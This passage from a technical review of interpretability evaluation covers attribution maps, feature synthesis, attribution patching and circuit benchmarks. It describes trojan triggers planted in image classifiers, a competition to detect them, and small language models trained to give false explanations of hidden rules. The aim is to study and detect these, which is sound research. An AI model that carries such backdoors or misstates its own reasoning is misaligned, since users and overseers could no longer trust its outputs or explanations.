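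The table makes it hard for a designer to choose a method because the effect of switching depends on the task. Replacing gradient times input with Grad-CAM would have been a large improvement for the first task and a small one for the second, but would, if anything, have made matters slightly worse for the third.

### Whether more faithful maps are more useful

Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they tried predicted when a method would help people, so designers can't use those scores to replace experiments with people. Measures of how complicated a map looks, and of how hard it is to tell which feature it points to, were better at predicting failures. The researchers see a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. For example, a list of all the network's weights would be completely faithful but useless to people, while a simple picture can be easy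 to understand but wrong.

The finding that faithfulness scores do not predict usefulness is weaker evidence than it may seem. With six methods in a task, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation. Faithfulness scores are also inconsistent with one another, and a score that does not predict usefulness may just be a poor test of faithfulness for that task.

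Nguyen and colleagues also report poor correlations between automatic scores and people's accuracy, but all three of their scores depend on whether a map overlaps with a box that a person has drawn around the object. A faithful map of the husky classifier would score badly because it marks the snow. The finding is a good reason to distrust these scores, but it isn't evidence for or against deletion or infidelity.

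Real attribution methods are also hard to compare because they differ in appearance as well as in faithfulness. For example, Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, while the plain gradient produces scattered dots. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing the explanations themselves. They asked 200 participants to predict how artificial time series would be classified, a task in which neither background knowledge nor visual intuition could help. The explanations looked like attributions, but the researchers knew the true classification rule and made them 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct.

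Some differences in correctness did not change how well people understood the rule. Correctness was the only thing that varied, so this is more direct evidence than a correlation across methods. Large differences may still matter, and the result may not carry over to photographs, where people bring their own expectations. Even so, a slightly better faithfulness score may make no difference to the people using a method.

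### Recent studies that change only the method

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that changes only the explanation method within one interface and measures how well people then predict the model's behavior, though several come close.

Zhou and colleagues changed only the visualization method in their blinded pilot, but they asked raters to judge clarity instead of making predictions. They also computed the similarity between raters' descriptions of each set of images, but raters can agree on a wrong description.

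*ConEx* (2026) reports user studies comparing three methods for highlighting concepts in photographs, with 58 participants. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five other highlighted concepts from the same category matched it best. Everyone saw examples from all three methods in random order. The task tests whether people can recognise a concept when they see it again, which they could do well without knowing how the classifier uses that concept.

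*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also compares three methods. All of them produced heatmaps, but switching methods unintentionally changed the graphic style too, which confused people in the pilot tests. The researchers had to standardise the style before the final survey, which asked respondents to pick up to two favourites from as many as six explanations of an animal photograph. The paper itself warns against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires.

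*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) kept the attribution method fixed and varied how the network was trained. Sixty-five graduate students rated plain gradient maps from three versions of the network for sufficiency and trust. A better rating may be due to the network, so it doesn't help in choosing a method. Trust is also a doubtful goal, since a persuasive map of a biased classifier could lead people to trust the classifier more than they should.

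### Researchers and longer investigations

Most of these participants were online workers, but many interpretability tools are for researchers. The available comparisons show little difference between experts and lay people. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 experts and 13 lay participants, and both groups did better with natural images. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 AI experts, who also found nearest training images significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. These groups are so small that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

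Like the other participants, the experts saw a fixed set of pictures and usually answered within seconds. A researcher studying a unit can spend hours on it, edit an image to see whether the activation falls, and look at the units it connects to. Synthetic images may be more useful as a source of hypotheses in that kind of work than as a quick guide to a photograph. The experiments don't rule this out, but they do undermine the idea that an icon is informative at a glance.

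Prediction is also only one thing people want from an interface. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that a map of a sports car can explain different things, such as why the network chose that category or why it chose a broader group of categories. A user who wants one explanation may misread a map that gives the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, measures prediction by how much an explanation raises the chance of predicting the model correctly, and repair by how much it raises the chance of fixing an error. A method could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an engineer repairing the husky classifier needs to notice the snow once, but may never have to predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph.

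None of these tasks quite fits the display that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat", because each tests icons or heatmaps alone, while the display combines them to indicate which channels mattered. A suitable experiment would keep the display's layout and photographs fixed, give each group of participants a different attribution method, and ask which of two channels would lower the Labrador score more if removed. Ablating each channel would give the correct answer. A second version of the experiment could change only the icons.

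## Finding a planted fault with attribution maps and synthesized features

In the experiments on prediction, researchers could get the right answer by running the network on photographs they already had. Someone looking for an unknown fault has no such answer to check against. An apparent fault, such as a classifier mistaking forks for insects, may not be real, and a tool that finds no fault may have missed one. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by planting a fault themselves. They train the network to give a particular wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears, confirm that it does, and see which tools help people find the trigger. Security researchers call such a fault a trojan or backdoor.

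### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark of planted faults from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They briefly retrained the network on data in which a small share of the images had both a trigger and a wrong label. This retraining lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points. They chose triggers that most people would recognise because they wanted to test tools meant for people.

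Four of the twelve triggers are patches, small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Four are styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain, which a style-transfer program applies to the whole photograph. The other four are natural objects already in the scene, such as a fork, which the network learned to associate with "cicada". Half of the patches and styles work only on photographs of a single category. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan. On new images, the patches worked 92 to 98 per cent of the time, the styles 82 to 100 per cent and the natural objects only 31 to 43 per cent.

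### Attribution maps of photographs that contain the trigger

An attribution method needs an input to explain, so Casper and colleagues gave 16 methods photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They used 100 photographs with the ResNet-50 and with VGG-19, an older classifier in which they had planted the same patches. They correlated each map's pixel scores with a mask that is 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere. *What Do You See?* (2020) earlier tested seven attribution methods on 36 altered classifiers, also scoring them by overlap with the trigger.

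Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, the control in Adebayo and colleagues' randomization experiment. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, beat it consistently. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average: the plain gradient, LIME, sampled Shapley values, and two methods that replace or shuffle input values. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient times input, did not.

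The score is harsher than it looks. Suppose the trigger covers a fraction $p$ of the photograph, and a map gives a score of 1 to a fraction $q$ of the pixels, all inside the trigger, and 0 to the rest. The correlation is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers about 8 per cent of a 224-by-224 photograph. If the network uses only a quarter of the smiley's area to recognise it, a map that marks exactly that quarter has a correlation of only 0.48. The signs of a map's values also affect the correlation. A map that gives +1 to half of the trigger's pixels, −1 to the other half and 0 to everything else has a correlation of 0, even though it marks exactly the trigger's pixels.

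This may have hurt most of the gradient-based methods, whose scores often change sign from pixel to pixel. The plain gradient was the only one of the ten to beat the edge detector on average, and Captum, the software library that Casper and colleagues used, returns the gradient's absolute value by default. If they kept that default, the plain gradient may have done better because its scores had no negative values. Occlusion also has an advantage, because it covers the photograph block by block, which gives a map made of blocks, and the trigger is a square. The result is therefore good evidence that many raw maps don't outline a trigger, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent what the network responds to.

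### Pictures of a trigger nobody has seen

For the other half of the benchmark, Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. These methods were given the category that the trigger produces and, where it mattered, the category it affects, but no images chosen to contain the trigger. Each method made 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective.

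Four of the nine methods are versions of feature visualization. Two visualize the output unit for the target category, and two visualize the ten units in the penultimate layer that most strongly support that category. Within each pair, one version builds the image from waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, while the other uses a small network (a CPPN) that computes each pixel's colour.

Other methods look for a patch that changes the classifier's output when pasted into photographs. The simplest method, called adversarial patches, adjusts the patch's pixels directly. RFLA-Perturb adjusts the internal activations of an image generator, and the new RFLA-Gen retrains the generator. SNAFUE, also new, starts from synthetic patches and searches 265,457 natural images for ones that affect the network similarly. TABOR was designed in security research to reconstruct small triggers.

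The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all of them. Each question offered eight possible triggers, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
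| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Visualization of penultimate units, waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Visualization of output unit, waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Visualization of penultimate units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Visualization of output unit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
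| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The two visualizations of the output unit have the same target and were tested with the same survey, so they differ mainly in how the program represents the image. People did no better than guessing with waves, but were right 37 per cent of the time with a CPPN. For the smiley, they were right 97 per cent of the time with a CPPN and 12 per cent with waves. A designer who assumed the two were interchangeable and chose waves would have lost nearly all of the benefit.

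Visualizing penultimate units resembles how Olah and colleagues rank channels by attribution and show their icons. To choose the units, Casper and colleagues doubled each unit's activation and measured how much the target category's score rose. Because only a linear layer follows, that rise equals activation times gradient. When generated with a CPPN, these icons did worse than a picture of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units recognise a trigger jointly and that single units add distracting features. Another likely cause is that they ranked the units on ordinary validation images, which would favour units that normally support "bullfrog" over any that respond to a smiley.

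Some pictures misled people. For the fork trigger, 98 per cent chose correctly with RFLA-Perturb but only 1 per cent with RFLA-Gen, far below chance. Combining all nine methods gave the best average, though it was not significantly better than the average for RFLA-Perturb alone. The combination is useful mainly because nobody could have predicted which method would fail on the fork.

No method did well on styles. This may be partly because several methods produce a small patch, which cannot reproduce a change to the whole photograph. TABOR, which Casper and colleagues let alter the whole image for those triggers, had the best average on styles. They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21 per cent for any method.

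### Why the two halves are not a contest

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools. This is plainly right in one respect, because an attribution map can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the engineer's images. But their evaluation doesn't compare the two kinds of tool on the same task.

| | Attribution | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A photograph containing the trigger | The category the trigger produces |
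| Task | Mark where the trigger is | Show what the trigger looks like |
| Triggers | Patches only | Patches, styles and natural objects |
| Score | Correlation with a mask | Share of people who identify the trigger |

An attribution map with a correlation of 0.3 might still help someone find the trigger at once, because the photograph underneath shows a smiley on a wallet. The correlation can't be computed for a synthesized image, even one of a perfect smiley, because there is no photograph to lay it over. Both halves of the evaluation also supply something an engineer would usually lack, either an image that triggers the fault or the name of the one affected category among 1,000.

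A fairer comparison would give both groups of participants the same photographs, each containing the trigger and several harmless objects, and ask which object caused the wrong label. One group would also see attribution maps and the other synthesized images. A control group with only the photographs would show how much each kind of explanation helps.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered 4,000 dollars for beating the survey's 49 per cent record, and 1,000 dollars for finding each of four other natural-object triggers that the organisers had secretly planted. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entry by Yun and colleagues set a new record.

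| Entry | Approach | Place in survey | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Improved version of RFLA-Gen | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Synthesized trigger, described and redrawn by generative models | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | List of words to which the network is sensitive | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Feature visualization with varied images | 4 | 3 of 4 |
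| Nguyen | SNAFUE | – | 1 of 4 |

The secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) are the more convincing test. The other twelve were already public, so entrants could tune their methods until the pictures resembled the known answers. Those who attempted the secret triggers had to commit to one guess each.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, complicates the contrast between attribution and synthesis. It converts a word into a direction $v$ in the network's activation space and multiplies that direction by the gradient of a category's score $y$ with respect to the activations $h$:

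$$S = v \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

This is a form of attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels, and it needs no photograph of the trigger. To separate planted associations from ordinary ones, Nicolson subtracted an unaltered ImageNet classifier's score from the altered network's score. For example, "punching bag" might have a sensitivity of 0.9 to "boxing gloves" in both networks, but a sensitivity to "potted plant" of 0.6 in the altered network and 0.1 in the unaltered one. The differences are 0 and 0.5, so "potted plant" ranks first.

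Yun and colleagues also compared the altered network with a clean one, so both entries that found all four secret triggers used this comparison. The comparison would be much less useful for finding a fault learned from ordinary data, because another classifier trained on the same photographs would probably have the same fault, and subtraction would then hide it.

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had predicted that strongly constrained images would do well, because the triggers were meaningful to people. A benchmark with such triggers favours methods that draw recognisable objects, and it can't reward a method for accurately depicting a fault that people have no word for. Researchers have since looked for triggers in other kinds of model, and *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a competition to identify those hidden in time-series forecasting models.

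### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can also build the images themselves, so that they know every object in the scene. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To measure how much a classifier relies on the beak, they render the same bird without it and record how far the output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered image resembles the images the network was trained on, unlike a photograph with some pixels replaced by grey.

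Hesse and colleagues compare these drops with the explanation's scores for the parts. For an attribution map, a part's score is the sum of the attributions over its pixels. Other types of explanation need different conversions, and they warn that this makes comparisons between types not entirely fair. They apply six tests to 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

Knowing how the images were made doesn't show which parts of the bird the network uses. The researchers drew their 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations, so one would expect only about four pairs of species to differ in the tail alone. For most birds, the other parts identify the species even without the tail. So a classifier could be right every time by relying on the beak and wings, on the feet and tail, or on all five parts.

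One of the tests allows for this by listing the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. If the explanation marks the parts $P$ and the sufficient sets are $P'_1, P'_2, \ldots$, its score for that image is

$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap P'_i|}{|P'_i|}$$

An explanation that highlights the beak and wings gets a full score if those parts are sufficient, even if the network used only the feet and tail. Removing one part at a time tests the network itself, but it misses redundancy, as ablation does for $\min(1, a+b)$. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test treats each part as if the network processed it separately. "Ground truth" in this benchmark therefore means the measured effect of a stated change, not a complete account of the network's reasoning.

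### Planted rules in language models

In *Pando*, a successor from 2026, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues give every method the same task and inputs. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule depends on one to four of them. Some copies learned to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no explanation.

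Two language models act as the investigator in this experiment. The first receives ten inputs with their answers, plus the output of at most one interpretability tool for those inputs, and writes a rule. The second applies the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. Only the tool's output changes between conditions, the control the 2023 benchmark lacked. No people took part, so the results don't measure how useful the tools are to people.

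When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them for a reason worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false reasons or none, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. RelP, which passes relevance scores back through the layers, helped most. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing (which links learned features into a diagram) and the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the last) did not reliably help. In a recap of *Pando*, one of the researchers reports that whether a field mattered to the rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, but less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in scores from methods that don't use gradients.

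### Whether planted faults are stronger and simpler than natural ones

The usual objection is that a planted fault is easy to find. Casper and colleagues accept that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than real debugging. Zhong and colleagues conclude that failures on planted rules are more informative than successes, since a tool that fails in a simple setting will probably fail in a harder one.

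The benchmark only partly supports the idea that planted faults are strong. The patch and style triggers were strong, but the natural-object triggers, including the secret ones, worked between 18 and 43 per cent of the time. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing a category's score tended to hide the planted trigger behind "stronger" natural features, and they changed their objective to reduce this. Nguyen's wrong guesses may show the same effect. He guessed boxing gloves for the trigger that produces "punching bag" and a barrel for the one that produces "drum", both of which a classifier would probably associate with those categories anyway.

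Stronger triggers also weren't easier to find. The styles were among the strongest triggers but the hardest to identify. The natural objects were the weakest, yet with the best methods people identified them most easily. Part of that difference may come from the survey, which offered words as answer choices for natural objects and pictures for the other types.

The more serious concern is that the planted faults are simple. Each has one trigger and one consequence, and the researchers chose triggers that can be named. A natural fault may depend on a combination of lighting, background and pose that no option in a multiple-choice survey describes. *Pando* has a similar limit, because each field corresponds to a few words of text, which suits methods that score words.

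The argument that failures are more informative also has exceptions, because failure on a planted fault counts heavily against a tool only if the tool could have represented the fault. Zhong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the original language model, not on the altered copies. Such an autoencoder might capture what the original model had learned but may lack a feature that arose while a copy was learning its rule. Similarly, a method that draws only patches cannot represent styles, so its failure on them is weak evidence about its value for localized faults.

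Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 with nothing planted in it. It found working examples of all nine pasting attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew from earlier research. They then searched 5,000 pairs of similar categories for natural patches that make the classifier mistake one category for the other. For 963 pairs, the best patch succeeded on at least half of the test photographs. Some of the faults are easy to describe. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope can make the classifier label it a carton, which anyone can check. When the categories were unrelated (clothing and traffic objects), only one patch in 1,000 did as well. At least one synthesis method can therefore find faults that nobody planted. But nobody has a complete list of the classifier's natural faults, so the experiment can't show how many SNAFUE missed.

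## Estimating the effect of internal components in language models

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a fault in a model, but not when they study a language model's ordinary behaviour. For ordinary behaviour, they usually treat the measured effect of changing a component as the standard and judge attribution methods by how closely their scores match it. Olah and colleagues had only their experience as evidence of such a match in GoogLeNet, but researchers have measured it in language models, including with a public benchmark.

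### Copying an activation from another prompt

Most language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, a small network of neurons, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.

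Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to a chosen behaviour. A much-studied case is indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher also needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The model runs on the second prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. It then runs on the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If $a$ and $a'$ are the activations on the first and second prompts and $F$ is the output of interest as a function of that activation, the effect is

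$$\Delta = F(a') - F(a)$$

The output is usually the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If this difference is 4 in the ordinary run and 1 after patching a certain head, the head's effect is −3.

This is ablation with a baseline taken from another prompt. A head that has the same activation on both prompts gets an effect of zero, even if the model can't produce a sensible sentence without it, so the choice of second prompt largely determines what the experiment measures. The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a+b)$, and both inputs are 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Copying $a$ from the second prompt into the first changes nothing, but copying it from the first into the second raises the output from 0 to 1, because $a$ is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary.

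As with ablation, each component needs a separate run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

### The straight-line estimate and where it fails

Attribution patching, Nanda's fast substitute, replaces $F$ with the straight line that touches it at $a$:

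$$F(a') \approx F(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. If the replacement activation $a'$ is zero, the estimate is activation times gradient with the sign reversed, so the formula in the 2018 interface is a special case.

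The estimate is bad when the slope at $a$ is very different from the slope on the way to $a'$. An attention head sets how much it copies from each position by comparing a query with a key, and the softmax function turns the resulting match scores into weights between 0 and 1. If only one match score $s$ varies, the weight is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the output is 4 times this weight, and patching the query moves $s$ from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, so the true effect is −1.99. But the weight has almost levelled off at $s = 6$, where the slope of the output is only about 0.01, so the estimate is −6 × 0.01 ≈ −0.06. A ranking based on this estimate would probably miss the query.

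Kramár and colleagues found that many of attribution patching's misses in Pythia-12B were due to saturated attention of this kind. Their variant, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example, it multiplies the true change in weight, −0.498, by 4 and gets −1.99. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

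AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is only 0.05. To avoid this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with five layers, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 5, and the other three passes give 0.05 each. The score is (5 + 0.15) / 4 ≈ 1.29. This is too high, but Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top-ranked components exactly afterwards, which exposes overestimates. An underestimated component can rank too low to be checked.

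They tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, measuring how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. Blocking layers helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The study tested only whether the estimates rank components correctly, so an interface that shows a score beside each component would also need evidence that the sizes of the estimates are accurate.

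### Averaging gradients or changing the backward pass

Integrated gradients can use the path from $a$ to $a'$. When only one component changes along the path, completeness makes that component's score equal to its patching effect. In the attention example, averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal steps is enough to give −1.99.

In a real model, this would again require separate runs for each component, so researchers use approximations. One method moves all the activations in a layer together and repeats this for every layer. Another uses less compute by moving only the model's input between the two prompts and collecting the gradients at all components along the way. Neither method follows the path that an individual patch would take, so their estimates may differ from the results of patching.

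Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but change what it computes. They borrow from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each component's share of the output score, its relevance, among the component's inputs. An input with activation $a$ receives relevance $a\rho$, where the coefficient $\rho$ comes from a rule for that type of layer. RelP (relevance patching) uses this coefficient in place of the gradient:

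$$\Delta \approx (a'-a)\cdot\rho$$

For linear layers, the rule they use gives the ordinary gradient. The other rules mostly treat part of a calculation as constant. Many MLPs use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a number that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows. The rule for GELU treats $\Phi(x)$ as fixed. At $x = -0.75$ the output is −0.17, but the slope is almost zero (0.0008), so attribution patching predicts nearly no change for any patch. The rule uses $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ instead. If the patch moves $x$ to 0, the rule predicts a change of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17, which matches the true change. If the patch moves $x$ to 2, it predicts 0.62, which is far below the true change of 2.12 but much closer than attribution patching's 0.002. For a very small patch, the gradient is the better choice because it is the true slope.

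A similar rule for normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size, treats the divisor as fixed. For example, a simplified layer that divides a vector by its length turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). Patching in (−3, 4), which has the same length, changes the first output by −1.2. The gradient estimate is only −0.77, because a small decrease in the 3 shortens the vector and reduces the divisor, and the estimate extends this effect to the whole change. With a fixed divisor, the estimate is −6/5 = −1.2, which is exact because the two lengths are equal. Nanda expects the lengths of real activations on the two prompts to be similar on average.

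Some models also multiply two signals in a gate. The rule for gates halves the credit that gradient times input would give each signal. For the product of 2 and 3, each signal gets 3 instead of 6, which matches its Shapley value.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with activation patching for five of these models, with attribution patching first in each cell and RelP second.

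| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP was better in every comparison except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. Its correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect results for small models may not hold for larger ones. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all a tenth of the true effects would have a correlation of 1.

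RelP doesn't solve the problem of saturated attention. Relevance propagation has a rule that treats attention weights as constant, which would give every query and key a score of zero. The experiments didn't use this rule, so the softmax kept its ordinary gradient. The next table compares the methods on the query example.

| Method | Cost for one prompt pair | Estimate (true effect −1.99) |
|---|---|---|
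| Activation patching | One forward pass per component | −1.99 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes, one backward | −0.06 |
| AtP\*, attention correction only | Less than two further forward passes | −1.99 |
| AtP\*, complete | Also one further backward pass per layer | Not worked out here |
| Integrated gradients, five points on the query's own path | Five gradient computations per component | −1.99 |
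| RelP, without the attention rule | Two forward passes, one backward | −0.06 |

Replacing attribution patching with RelP would therefore not improve a display's scores for queries and keys, but it might greatly improve the scores for MLPs. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients for selecting sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The features selected by each method preserved the model's behaviour about equally well, and RelP required less computation.

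### Using a few exact measurements to correct the rest

One can measure some of attribution patching's errors instead of looking for a better formula. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a varied sample of components exactly and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It then exactly patches the components with the largest estimates with its remaining budget. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.92, the median is 0.02, which is a sensible correction for a typical component, whereas adding the mean, 0.20, would make most of the estimates worse.

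With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where it measured about 1 per cent of the neurons, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent. The sample has to be varied, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead. *When Attribution Patching Lies*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, adds a second-order term that accounts for the curvature of $F$ and requires no exact measurements.

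Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next, so measurements on earlier prompts can help correct estimates on later ones. This correction reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent for factual questions, but increased it by 52 per cent for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. A designer would need to test it on each new task before relying on it.

### A benchmark for finding circuits

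All these studies compare estimates for single components, but researchers often want to find a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task mostly by itself. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenging part. The four language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues tested only some combinations of task and model, partly because the weaker models can't do every task.

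A method scores the network's edges, which are the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring edges and replaces what passes along the rest with values from a second prompt. If $m$ is the difference in logits between the two answers, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. A circuit that behaves like the whole network scores 1. The benchmark computes this for circuits $C_k$ that keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, at ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent, and combines the results in two ways:

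$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole network, −4 with every edge replaced and 6 for a circuit that omits edges working against the right answer. The circuit's faithfulness is 10/8 = 1.25. The excess over 1 raises CPR, which is higher for circuits that perform well. It also raises CMD, which measures how far the circuit departs from the network's actual behaviour, so lower is better. The table gives CMD on a selection of tasks.

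| Method for scoring edges | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, input path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
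| Integrated gradients, activation path | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients along the input path performs best on average, but its lead on CMD is small. Across the 11 combinations of task and model, it averages 0.068, compared with 0.075 for attribution patching. Without the result for IOI in Qwen, attribution patching would be slightly ahead.

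CMD is also a poor measure of small circuits, because the integral weights each size by its share of the edges. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 with up to 1 per cent of the edges and 1 with 2 per cent or more, the method would score about 0.014, close to the best results in the table. For someone who can inspect only a few dozen edges, faithfulness at that size is a more useful measure.

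Exact patching did well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen, even though it measures the effects that the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples because exact patching is so slow, and the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing many together. For example, if an output is $\min(1, a+b)$ and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so a method that selects inputs by their individual effects would drop both and lose the output. A method that matches exact patching more closely therefore may not choose a better circuit.

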